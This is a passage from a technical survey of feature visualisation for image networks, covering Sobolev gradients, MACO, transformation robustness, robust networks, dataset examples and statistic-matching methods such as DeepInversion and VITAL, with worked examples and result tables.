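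Finally, Lucent passes the colour values through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This keeps the pixel values within the range a screen can display, so they need no separate cap.

### Sobolev gradients

The direction of steepest ascent depends on how one measures the length of a step. The ordinary gradient goes with the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, in which a rough change counts no more than a smooth one. Baust and colleagues replaced this with a Sobolev distance, which adds γ times the squared differences between neighbouring changes. The steepest direction becomes

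(Id − γΔ)⁻¹ ∂a/∂x,

where Id leaves an image as it is and Δ, the Laplacian, measures how far each pixel differs from the average of its neighbours. A program can compute this by applying a fixed filter to the gradient.

Along one dimension, the filter multiplies a wave with f cycles per pixel by 1/(1 + 4γ sin²(πf)). With γ = 1, it keeps 87% of a wave 16 pixels long and 20% of the shortest possible wave, 2 pixels long, so it keeps far more fine detail than a Gaussian blur one pixel wide. When γ is large, the factor falls roughly as 1/f². The square of the weights used by Olah and colleagues, w = 1/f, also falls as 1/f², so plain ascent with those weights is very nearly ascent along a Sobolev gradient.

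Baust and colleagues put the filtering methods into a single update,

x ← Kₑ(x + ηK_f ∂a/∂x),

in which K_f filters the gradient and Kₑ filters the image. For the class "king crab" in VGG19, Sobolev filters gave crisper pictures than Gaussian filters of the same size. In their inversion test on VGG19, filtering only the gradient did almost as well as total variation, preserving the class in 43.5% of cases, and it needed no special solver. For DenseNet121 the figure was only 4.5%, less than half of what they got by filtering the image as well. They suggest that newer architectures have more complex gradients and need more elaborate regularisation.

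### Fixing the magnitudes

The 1/f weights also worked less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used them to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer (ViT). On average, these pictures had far more energy at high frequencies than the ImageNet training images. Fel and colleagues did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG, and they suspect that the weights are too weak for very deep models. This is plausible because the weights only slow the growth of high frequencies, and nothing in the objective stops it. But depth may not be the whole explanation, because a ViT differs from VGG in many other ways.

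Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), does not let the magnitudes change at all. The program computes the average magnitude r of each wave over a set of photographs such as ImageNet, which it needs to do only once. It then searches for the phases

φ* = argmax E[a(τ(F⁻¹(re^(iφ))))],

where τ is a random transformation of the image and E is the average over such transformations. At each step the program builds an image from r and the current phases, transforms it, runs it through the network and follows the gradient back to the phases. Turning a phase by a small angle δ moves the coefficient by rδ, at right angles to its current direction in the complex plane. The update therefore uses only the part of the gradient that shifts a wave's bands and discards the part that would make the wave stronger or weaker. The search has half as many values to adjust as one that changes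 both magnitude and phase, and there is no penalty strength λ to choose.

Fixing the magnitudes also keeps two of the earlier penalties constant across all images that satisfy the constraint exactly. By Parseval's theorem, the sum of the squared pixel values depends only on the magnitudes, and so does the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, apart from effects at the borders. MACO therefore can't improve its score by adding contrast or fine noise, but it can still create edges by lining up the phases.

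Fel and colleagues use only two transformations. They add uniform noise between -0.1 and 0.1 to every pixel, and they enlarge a random crop that covers 25% of the image on average. Each run takes 256 steps with NAdam, a variant of Adam.

They chose to optimise the phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase, but classifiers may depend on magnitudes more than people do. Yıldırım tested two small classifiers on images that combined the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another, and the prediction followed the phases in only about 14% of cases. When Yıldırım made a similar swap inside the networks, the figure rose to about 75%. The combined photographs are unusual inputs, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the result gives some reason to think that the magnitudes of an input image matter to a network.

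### The transparency map

Optimised pictures often contain repeated or irrelevant material in areas that hardly affect the unit. The problem may be worse with fixed magnitudes, because the search cannot leave an area blank just by weakening the waves. Fel and colleagues therefore make the unimportant areas transparent. Their program averages the pixel gradients from every step, keeps areas with a large average opaque and fades out the rest. Backpropagation already computes the pixel gradients to get the phase gradients, so this needs no extra gradient computation. The transparency only changes how the finished picture looks.

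### How MACO scored

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 1/f weights and with optimisation in pixels, giving the two older methods the same ten transformations. They made 500 pictures per network, each for a different ImageNet class, and evaluated them with three scores. The plausibility distance measures how far a picture lies from photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. FID compares the feature statistics of the pictures with those of real images. Lower is better for both scores. The transfer score is the percentage of pictures that another classifier assigns to the intended class, averaged over six classifiers. FlexiViT is a vision transformer that can divide images into patches of different sizes, and ResNetV2 is a convolutional network.

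| Score and method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility distance, MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| Plausibility distance, 1/f weights | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| Plausibility distance, pixels | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| FID, MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| FID, 1/f weights | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| FID, pixels | 247 | 269 | 346 |
| Transfer, MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| Transfer, 1/f weights | 40% | 40% | 38% |

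MACO did best throughout, but its lead in FID was small, especially on ResNetV2. FID also favours MACO, since it measures similarity to photographs and MACO takes its magnitudes from photographs. The transfer scores are stronger evidence, because an image that exploited quirks of one network would probably not work on six others.

The comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from fixing the magnitudes, because MACO also had different transformations. Fel and colleagues removed its parts one after another on FlexiViT:

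| Version | Plausibility distance | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 572 | 211 | 5.1 |
| Without the transparency map | 618 | 208 | 5.1 |
| Also without crops | 680 | 299 | 8.2 |
| Also without noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| 1/f weights with transformations | 673 | 259 | 3.2 |
| 1/f weights alone | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

Without the crops and the noise, MACO keeps only the fixed magnitudes, and its plausibility distance is slightly better than that of the 1/f weights alone but its FID is slightly worse. Most of MACO's improvement in FID came from the random crops. Fixing the magnitudes may make the crops more effective, but testing this would require using the same crops with the 1/f weights. The last column shows that the crops and noise together cut the logit by more than half, so the more natural pictures activated the unit less.

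### Whether the pictures helped people

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the pictures help people predict what a network will do. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that activated a class output more. One group saw pictures made with the 1/f weights, two groups saw MACO pictures, one with the transparency map and one without, and a control group saw none. The study covered 19 classes and three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT. In a pilot with easier photographs, participants who saw no pictures answered 83% of the questions correctly, so Fel and colleagues made the task harder by moving the squares.

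The analysis covered 174 participants, after excluding 17 who had done significantly worse than chance. Compared with the control group, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.0 times as high with MACO and the map, and about 2.5 times as high with MACO alone. The difference between the two MACO groups was not significant, so there is no sign that the map helped. Pictures made with the 1/f weights did not help significantly compared with the control, and the group that saw them did worse than both MACO groups.

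Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models where the older method does not, but their study gives stronger evidence for an overall benefit than for a special benefit with deep networks. In their final analysis, they assumed that each method's benefit was the same across all three networks, and this fitted the data about as well as letting the benefit vary by network. People also found the ViT harder to predict than the two convolutional networks.

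### The average spectrum as a prior

MACO has no penalty term, but it makes a strong assumption about images. It gives zero probability to every image whose magnitudes differ from the average, which excludes practically all photographs. For example, a picture of a zebra has unusually strong waves at the spacing of its stripes, and a clear sky has hardly any fine detail. The warning about handmade regularisers in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore also applies to a fixed spectrum.

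MACO's constraint can obscure the feature a unit detects, for example when a linear unit detects stripes of one width. If an L2 penalty bounds the pixels instead, the best image contains only those stripes. MACO can shift the stripes into the best position but can't make them stronger than in the average photograph. The other waves don't affect the unit, so they keep their random starting phases and full strength. The result looks like cloudy noise with faint stripes. Fel and colleagues concede that a picture may need to depart from the natural spectrum to be informative, for instance to reveal that a network relies on an irrelevant cue.

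Newer methods have outperformed MACO. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) outscored it on all five networks tested by matching the activations of real photographs. In the same tests, the 1/f weights had a better FID than MACO on three of the five networks. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* uses an image generator to make its pictures, and its method received an average human rating of 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 1.92 for MACO.

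## Random shifts, rotations and scalings during optimisation

The random crops that account for most of MACO's gain in FID belong to an older family of techniques called transformation robustness. Before each optimisation step, the program makes small random changes to the image, which favours images that still activate the unit after such changes. Shifting a photograph of a dog three pixels to the left leaves the dog recognisable, but the same shift can remove most of the effect of noise that fits a network's weights pixel by pixel.

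### Averaging over transformations

As in MACO's objective, τ is a random transformation, such as a shift of a few pixels. Instead of a(x), the program maximises

E[a(τ(x))],

the average activation over all the transformations it might draw. An exact average would require running the network on every transformed copy of the image, so the program draws a single transformation per step:

```
repeat:
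    draw a random transformation τ
    y = τ(x)                               (a changed copy of the image)
    g = gradient of a(y) with respect to x
    x = x + η g
```

Backpropagation carries the gradient through the network and then through the transformation τ to the original image. If τ is a shift, the second step shifts the gradient back. If τ is a rotation or a change of scale, each new pixel is a weighted average of a few old ones, and backpropagation divides the new pixel's gradient among the old ones in the same proportions. The gradient for one random transformation differs from the gradient of the average over all transformations, but the differences tend to cancel over hundreds of steps.

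Some programs transform the image itself and never undo the change. The pseudocode in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* does this and runs for only 20 steps. With so few random shifts, there is little to average, which may be one reason traces of high-frequency patterns remained in the paper's images.

The method works with any transformation that lets a gradient through, including added noise, changes of colour and, for video, shifts in time.

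### From jitter to the standard set

Random shifting, or jitter, came out of Google's work on DeepDream. The code, released with Google Research's post *DeepDream*, shifts the image by up to 32 pixels in each direction, takes a gradient step and shifts the image back. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a blog post published two weeks earlier, doesn't mention jitter. It reports only that optimisation works much better with a constraint that makes the image statistically similar to photographs, for instance by requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated.

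Mahendran and Vedaldi adopted jitter the same year and wrote it as an average over shifts. It produced larger and crisper structures in their pictures for AlexNet's "tree frog" output. Nguyen and colleagues used a 272 × 272 pixel canvas and optimised a different 227 × 227 pixel window of it at each step. They also found the results crisp, but the colours remained unnatural and fragments of objects still repeated.

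*Feature Visualization* extended jitter to a sequence of transformations. At each step, the program pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. The padding prevents edge artefacts.

Researchers still use variants of this sequence, often on units other than neurons. *SALVE* (2025) applies padding, jitter, scaling and rotation to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. It also keeps total variation and L2 penalties. *Probing the Probes* (2025) visualises directions in a layer's activations that stand for concepts such as "car" or "horse". The search often produced high-frequency artefacts without transformations, but with the default rotation, scaling and cropping, the pictures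 were consistent with the real images that best matched each concept.

### Why shifting suppresses noise

A simple example is a unit that computes a weighted sum along one dimension, a(x) = w·x, with the image shifted by −1, 0 or +1 pixel with equal probability. Shifting the image one pixel to the right has the same effect on the activation as shifting the weights one pixel to the left. The average activation is therefore v·x, where v is the average of three copies of w, one shifted left, one unshifted and one shifted right. Its gradient is v, a blurred version of the weights.

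For a wave cos(ωn), where n is the pixel's position and ω the wave's frequency in radians per pixel, the two shifted copies add up to

cos(ω(n − 1)) + cos(ω(n + 1)) = 2 cos ω cos(ωn).

Averaging all three copies thus multiplies the wave by (1 + 2 cos ω)/3. A wave 32 pixels long has ω = 2π/32 and keeps 0.99 of its strength, while a wave three pixels long disappears. Alternating pixels form the finest wave, with ω = π and a factor of −⅓, so it loses two thirds of its strength and its light and dark pixels swap places.

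For this unit, jitter has the same effect as filtering the gradient. In a deep network, the two differ because only jitter changes the objective and so moves its maxima.

If the shifts in this example range over 16 pixels either way, even the wave 32 pixels long keeps only about 3% of its strength, so the picture for a linear unit would be extremely blurred. Yet pictures made with this much jitter are usually crisp, probably because most of them don't show a unit tied to one position. *Feature Visualization*, for example, mostly maximises whole channels. In a fully shift-invariant network, moving the image only moves the channel's activations, so their average stays the same. Then a(τ(x)) = a(x) for every shift, and jitter has no effect on the objective.

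Real networks are not fully shift-invariant because of their strides and borders, and jitter on a channel acts mainly on the resulting artefacts. The three-pixel filter with a stride of two gives alternate pixels one and two contributions, and shifting the image by one pixel swaps the two groups. If the filter's weights are equal and the program makes this shift half the time, every pixel receives 1.5 contributions on average and the checkerboard cancels. Mahendran and Vedaldi likewise explain that jitter counteracts the downsampling in early layers. Strides multiply from layer to layer, and in AlexNet the combined stride grows from 4 pixels after the first layer to 32 after the last pooling layer. An artefact from the deepest layers can therefore repeat every 32 pixels, and only shifts that cover all 32 positions would even it out completely.

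Rotation and scaling move pixels far from the centre of the image much more than those near it. At 100 pixels from the centre, a 5-degree rotation moves a pixel by almost 9 pixels, and a 5% enlargement moves it by 5. Both also shift pixels by fractions of a pixel, which requires averaging between neighbours. A shift of exactly half a pixel turns a row of alternating zeros and ones into a uniform ½, so a pattern that fine can't contribute to the activation there.

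### How strong the transformations should be

In *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2019) varied jitter, total variation and a penalty that pulls the image towards the average brain scan. Jitter had the strongest effect, and 2 or 3 pixels were enough to reduce high-frequency noise and bring out clear shapes. However, they could not tell whether these shapes matched what the filters detect.

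*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* compares four strengths on channels of a diffusion model:

| Level | Jitter | Rotation | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none | dense, repeating high-frequency artefacts |
| 1 | 1 pixel | 5° | 1.1 | fewer artefacts, structure preserved |
| 2 | 8 pixels | 15° | 1.2 | structure washed out |
| 3 | 16 pixels | 45° | 1.8 | structure washed out |

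Level 1 was best in most comparisons. Because all three transformations increased in strength together, the test doesn't show which of them made the images worse at higher levels. For one channel, however, strong transformations changed a muddy, crowd-like image into a clear cable-like structure, which matched the real images that activated the channel. Transformation strength can therefore affect which of a unit's preferred patterns appears, as well as how clean the image looks.

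Fel and colleagues call it common knowledge that deeper networks need more and stronger transformations, though they don't measure this directly. They also report that the 1/f weights fail on modern architectures however many transformations are added. In their ablation on FlexiViT, adding transformations to the 1/f weights improved the FID but cut the logit by about three quarters. Some loss of activation is unavoidable, because an image that must work in many positions can't be tuned perfectly to one.

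The right amount of jitter also depends on the layer, especially for a single neuron. A neuron in AlexNet's first layer receives input from only 11 × 11 pixels, so a 16-pixel shift moves its pattern entirely outside that area. A neuron in the last convolutional layer receives input from 163 × 163 pixels, so most of the pattern stays inside. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) reports that images made with strong jitter did not reliably activate the neuron at the centre, so its program used no jitter in early blocks, 4 pixels in the middle ones and 16 in the deepest. This made the activations more accurate but the images somewhat less readable.

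Transformations can also hide what a unit detects. Suppose a linear unit detects long vertical stripes that repeat every 8 pixels. At a height of 46 pixels above the centre, a rotation of 5 degrees shifts the stripes sideways by 4 pixels, so light bands fall where dark ones were. Averaged over angles from −5 to 5 degrees, the unit's weights at that height nearly cancel, and the picture shows clear stripes only near the centre. A viewer would miss that the unit responds to long, straight stripes. Random scaling similarly obscures what a unit detects if it responds to one exact size, and jitter obscures it if the unit responds at one exact place.

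Like a penalty, transformation robustness is an assumption the researcher adds. It is a weaker assumption about what images should look like than a smoothness penalty, and it allows sharp edges. But if a network depends on the exact alignment of pixels, images optimised under these transformations won't show it.

### Augmentations instead of penalties

In *Plug-In Inversion*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) dropped penalties to avoid tuning their strengths for each network. Their method produces pictures of classes using only jitter, random colour changes and gradual enlargement of the image. They used the same settings for every network in their main tests.

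The colour change, ColorShift, replaces each colour channel of the image with

σx − μ,

where μ is a random number between −1 and 1 and σ is e raised to another such number. Contrast therefore varies from about 0.37 to 2.7 times the original. The program averages the loss over up to 32 differently coloured copies at each step, although one or two copies already gave satisfactory pictures.

Unlike averaging over shifts, averaging over colours with ColorShift can't filter out noise in a linear unit. For such a unit, μ averages to zero and σ to about 1.18, so the average gradient is 1.18w, which has the same pattern as w. ColorShift's benefit must therefore come from the nonlinear parts of the network. Ghiasi and colleagues conjecture that when unnatural colours are forced on the image, the search has to find meaningful content to reach a high class score.

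They tested ColorShift together with a total variation penalty on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and judged the results by eye. Without ColorShift, a weak penalty left noise and a strong one caused blur. With it, the penalty's strength hardly affected the pictures, and the method still worked when they removed the penalty. ColorShift also did better than the other augmentations they tried, including flips, random crops and conversion to grey.

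The other two parts, zoom and centring, improve the composition. For a final image of 224 × 224 pixels, the program starts with 28 × 28 pixels of noise. In the first of seven stages, it enlarges this patch to 42 × 42, surrounds it with fresh noise to make 56 × 56, and optimises the result for 400 steps. Each later stage adds 28 pixels to the width and height. Zoom forms the large shapes before the details. Centring builds the picture outwards from the middle; without it, parts of the object scattered towards the edges. With 32 coloured copies, one picture takes 7 × 400 × 32 = 89,600 passes through the network, compared with 2,560 for the pictures in *Feature Visualization*.

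The same settings gave recognisable pictures for convolutional networks, vision transformers and networks built only from fully connected layers. This suggests that the failures Fel and colleagues saw on modern networks do not reflect a general limit of random transformations. But augmentations did not beat penalties on every network. For ResMLP, one of the fully connected networks, other classifiers recognised the intended class in 49.2% of the Plug-In Inversion pictures and 51.3% of those made with L2 and total variation penalties. The colours remain unnatural. Ghiasi and colleagues improved them by using a finished picture as the starting point for DeepInversion, a method that matches channel statistics stored in the network during training. This mostly preserved the composition.

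### Networks that are robust already

Transformation robustness requires the image to withstand small changes. Adversarial training similarly requires the network to withstand small changes to its input, so the network's visualisations need less regularisation. An alteration of length ε can change a weighted sum w·x by up to ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Training against such alterations therefore discourages large weights unless they help to separate the classes by more than the alteration can undo. This should shrink many of the weights that respond to faint noise.

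Engstrom and colleagues found evidence for this in inversion. On an ordinary network, they could make a photograph's activations in the second-to-last layer nearly match those of a completely different photograph while leaving its appearance almost the same. On the robust network, a close match required changes far larger than those used in training, and the altered image came to resemble the target. Gradient ascent on the robust network therefore has fewer ways to raise an activation through meaningless changes to the image.

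Engstrom and colleagues also compared their unregularised pictures from the robust network with pictures from an ordinary VGG16 made with jitter and rotation. The two networks had different architectures, but the researchers chose VGG16 because it gave the best pictures among the ordinary networks. The transformations improved the VGG16 pictures, but they were still much harder to recognise than those from the robust network. The researchers argue that regularisation can make a picture more attractive without showing that the unit corresponds to a recognisable concept.

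Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it searches for a harmful alteration of every training image. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that a search of one gradient step is enough for readable features, though they were slightly less complex than with seven steps. Adversarial training also helps with models other than classifiers. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) covers CLIP, a pair of networks that maps images and captions into a shared space. The visualisation starts from a nearly grey image and changes it to match a given caption or photograph. Its only regulariser is a limit of 100 on the length of the total change. This limit is loose, since in a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels it allows each value to change by typically about a quarter of the full brightness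 range. Only the robust versions of CLIP gave interpretable pictures.

Readable pictures do not prove that a robust network categorises images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes a search through an image generator's outputs for pictures that two robust classifiers confidently assigned to different classes. In 10,080 judgements on 1,008 such pictures, people classified them consistently, but individual networks mostly agreed with people no more often than chance. The search picked cases where the networks disagree, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. But feature visualisation also searches for extreme images, and a picture that looks like a dog to a person may activate the network strongly for some other reason.

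## Real images as examples, starting points and targets

Penalties, Fourier weights and random transformations each rely on a simple rule about what images look like. Photographs can replace these rules. Researchers show people the photographs that activate a unit most, start the search from photographs instead of noise, or adjust an image until its activations resemble those of photographs.

### Photographs shown as they are

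To find dataset examples for a unit, a program runs a collection of images through the network, records the unit's activation for each one and displays the images with the highest values. A channel or a sparse-autoencoder (SAE) feature has one activation per position, so the program averages these to give each image one score. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) ranked images this way for SAE features in two vision models and kept the top five for each feature.

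Real images need no regulariser, and a large collection usually contains several kinds of image that activate a unit. Researchers can also look at images from across the whole range of activations. Optimisation generally gives just one extreme image, as *Feature Visualization* points out, or two if the researcher also searches for the lowest activation.

The lower part of the range is informative. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, different kinds of evidence about an SAE feature and asked it which of two new photographs activates the feature more. The network represented the two photographs in each pair similarly overall, but their activations for this feature were very different. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for features of DINOv3, a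 vision transformer, on photographs of birds (the NABirds dataset), cars and ImageNet classes. In the last row, the model also saw photographs edited to turn the feature up or down.

| Evidence | NABirds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| High-activation images | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| High- and low-activation images | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| High, low and edited images | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

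Low-activation images helped most with birds and cars, probably because two birds can look almost identical apart from the feature in question. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), explanations of visual neurons written from high-activation samples predicted activations better than those written from random samples, scoring 0.160 against 0.140. However, the test used only samples from each neuron's top 20, so an explanation got no credit for predicting when the neuron stays inactive.

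High-activation images also make it hard to separate things that often appear together, such as a bird and the branch it sits on. Suppose a unit detects branches, and 90% of the photographs with prominent branches also contain a bird. The chance that all of the top five contain a bird is 0.9⁵, or 59%, in which case a viewer would probably take the unit for a bird detector. Showing more images helps, but if every photograph with prominent branches contains a bird, no selection can separate the two.

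Ferrando and colleagues call this contextual bias. They had a language model explain features from their top images, and compared these explanations with ones from steering, which feeds the vision model a blank white image, adds the feature to its activations and asks the language model what it sees. They examined the 300 features for which the two kinds of explanation differed most in how well they located the active area. When a heatmap marked the active area in the top images, 125 of the resulting explanations in each vision model named an animal for a background feature. When masks hid the inactive patches, the count fell to 23 in one model and 19 in the other. These features are extreme cases, so the counts do not give the usual error rate.

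Context can also help. In another test, an image generator drew each explanation, and the researchers checked whether the drawing activated the feature more than a random ImageNet image did. For the vision model in Gemma 3, the drawing did so in 79% of comparisons for explanations based on heatmaps, 72% for masks and 67.5% for steering alone. Steering the model while it processed the top images with heatmaps gave the highest rate, 84%.

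Masks cannot separate properties that occur in the same place, such as the colour and texture of a bird's plumage. Gu and colleagues found two SAE features that were active on nearly the same images and regions, but one responded to the presence of a pattern and the other to its density. They told the features apart by changing the strength of each one in a photograph and decoding the result into an image. These are the edited images in the table, and they helped with birds and cars but not with ImageNet.

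A collection of images may also lack a unit's preferred stimulus. The top images are then only the closest substitutes, and you can't tell this from the ranking.

### Patches in vision transformers

In a convolutional network, researchers can remove some irrelevant content by cropping each photograph to the pixels that feed into the neuron. In a vision transformer, attention can bring in information from any patch of the image, so the right crop is harder to find.

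*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports on about 6,600 hand-labelled SAE features from all layers of three vision transformers. Many features in early layers fire on only a few patches, sometimes just one. A 224 × 224 image contains 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so the full photograph gives almost no hint of what such a feature detects. One feature in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only when they line up with the patch grid. The researchers therefore displayed the most active patches next to the full images. They did not use optimised images, citing experiments in which real images worked better.

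In later layers, even the patch where a feature is most active can fail to show what the feature responds to. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature they label "Despair", which responds when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. In their example, the feature's highest activation is at a patch of floor in the background, so a crop around that patch would show only floor.

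Han and colleagues used an attribution method to trace a feature's activation back through the network to the image patches that caused it. To test the result, they began with a blank image and inserted patches from the photograph one at a time. The feature's activation recovered faster when they started with the patches with the highest attribution than with those where the feature was most active. They also inspected 100 features in each layer by hand. Features whose activation and cause lay in different places were rare before layer 9 and made up about 14% at layer 22. The exact figure depends on their judgement, but the rise fits the way attention mixes information from across the image.

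### Photographs as starting points

Since gradient ascent climbs to a nearby peak, a different starting image can lead to a different picture. Nguyen and colleagues used this in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* to show the different kinds of image, or facets, that activate the same unit. The class "bell pepper", for instance, covers red and green peppers, whole and cut. They suspected that from a random start, different parts of the picture develop towards different facets and end up as mismatched fragments. For a class output of CaffeNet, their method has five steps:

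1. Run the roughly 1,300 training images of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of the layer before the output.
2. Reduce these to 50 numbers per image with principal component analysis, and then to two with t-SNE, which places similar images close together on a map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Start activation maximisation from each average, using total variation and jitter.

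Averaging 15 photographs keeps the colours and layout they share. Details that vary independently keep about 1/√15, or 26%, of their contrast. Nguyen and colleagues got better results with 15 images than with one, or with 50 or more.

Visualisations of the class "grocery store" showed rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. The network ranked "custard apple" or "fig" first and "grocery store" second for some of the produce pictures, which is reasonable for pictures full of fruit. Colours also improved, most visibly in the backgrounds.

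For hidden neurons, the method takes the 1,000 images or image patches, out of 50,000, that activate the neuron most, and clusters them. Neurons in the first two layers had no clearly different facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed more and more, first in pose and colour and later in the objects they showed. The visualisation of one neuron in the sixth layer looked like a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 images that activated it most also included whales and sharks, so the neuron may detect underwater scenes in general, or the clustering may have failed to separate the animals.

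A search that starts from a photograph often ends at a different image. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a blend of two images from different clusters, they usually got one facet or the other, not a hybrid. They got a whole pepper from a photograph of a stuffed one. For one hidden neuron, starting images as different as a photocopier and a truck both led to a yellow dog. A missing facet is hard to interpret. In the pepper example, the network's pepper output may not respond to stuffing, or whole peppers may have a much larger basin of attraction.

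The researcher chooses the number of clusters, and ten clusters always give ten starting points, even if the unit has only two facets. For class outputs, the clusters come from all the training images of the class, whether or not they activate the output strongly.

*Feature Visualization* gets variety without using photographs in the search. The program optimises several images together and adds a term that lowers the score when they resemble each other. For each image, it computes a Gram matrix G from the activations in one layer:

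Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p),

where aᵢ(p) is the activation of channel i at position p and the sum covers all positions. An entry is large if two channels are strongly active in the same places. The diversity term is

C = − Σ cos(G_k, G_l),

where k and l run over all pairs of different images and cos is the cosine similarity of their matrices. The program maximises this term together with the activations. Moving a pattern to another part of an image leaves G unchanged, so the term favours differences in texture and combinations of features much more than differences in layout.

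One GoogLeNet channel shows the benefit of a diversity term. The picture made without the term contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel responded to the top of a dog's head. With the term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur seemed a better description. The dataset examples also fit this description, and even included a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

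The diversity term can also force unrelated details such as eyes into a picture, and it does not divide facets naturally. For a channel that responds to balls, it mixed different types of ball instead of separating footballs from golf balls. *Feature Visualization* concludes that methods based on a dataset divide facets more naturally but may be less informative about how the network treats other data.

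Later methods can also start from a generated image. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* describes a program that first uses a diffusion model to generate an image with the target feature turned up. It then optimises from that image for only 100 steps, which takes about a minute per feature.

### Matching stored statistics

A starting image affects only the beginning of the search. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepInversion, which uses information from photographs throughout the search without needing the photographs. It relies on batch normalisation layers, which subtract each channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation. During training, these layers store running averages of the means and variances, so the finished network contains a summary of its training images.

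DeepInversion generates a batch of images together. At each layer l, it compares the batch's channel means μ and variances σ² with the stored values m and v:

R = Σ ‖μ_l − m_l‖ + Σ ‖σ²_l − v_l‖.

The program minimises R along with a classification loss, total variation and an L2 penalty. R goes up if static or unnatural colours cause unusual activations anywhere in the network.

Yin and colleagues wanted images that could replace a missing training set. They generated small images from a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, and used them to train a second network. The second network's accuracy on real photographs was 13.6% when the images came from the classification loss alone, 30.0% with the two penalties and 91.4% with R as well. The first network's accuracy was 95.4%. The images therefore contained class information that another network could use, though the test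 doesn't measure whether people can interpret them.

Very different patterns of activation can have the same mean and variance. A channel with activations of 0, 4, 4 and 4 at four positions has a mean of 3 and a variance of 3, and so does one with 2, 2, 2 and 6. The first is strongly active at three of the four positions, while the second has a single peak. Yin and colleagues assume that activations follow a normal distribution, which the mean and variance would fully determine.

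The stored values also describe all classes together, so they reflect features, such as fur, that a picture of a goldfish should not contain. A batch with many classes can match the values more naturally. In tests by Görgün and colleagues on ResNet50, CLIP, a pair of networks that matches images with captions, assigned the intended class to 29.9% of the pictures generated in batches of 64 and 4.7% of those generated singly. Networks without batch normalisation, including ordinary vision transformers, have no stored statistics to match.

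### Matching sorted activations

VITAL, Görgün and colleagues' method, takes its statistics directly from photographs and compares whole distributions. For a class output, the program runs 50 random photographs of the class through the network as references. It then processes each channel in the same way in several layers, five in most of their tests.

Take a channel with four positions and just two references:

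| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Reference B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Generated image | 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Target for the generated image | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

The program sorts each reference's activations from low to high, giving 0, 0, 2, 6 and 0, 0, 2, 4, and averages the two lists to get 0, 0, 2, 5. It then assigns these values by rank as targets for the generated image's activations. The highest activation, 7, is at position 2, so that position gets the highest target, 5. The second-highest activation, 6, gets the target 2, and the other two get 0.

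The loss is the average squared difference between activations and targets, here (3² + 2² + 5² + 4²)/4 = 13.5. Backpropagation treats the assigned targets as fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Every activation is above its target, so the next step should lower all four. Activation maximisation on this channel would raise them, which is how a picture fills up with copies of the same dog's head.

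The full loss sums these differences over channels and layers and adds weak total variation and L2 penalties. The program also uses jitter and a transparency map like MACO's. LEAPS, a method for video networks, takes its targets from a single stimulus video.

The program sorts each channel separately, which discards position. The loss therefore does not directly constrain where a feature appears, although deeper layers respond to combinations of features and so constrain the arrangement to some extent. This may explain the failures that Görgün and colleagues report, such as the unrealistic structure of a Persian cat and the difficulty people had with vacuum cleaners and ambulances.

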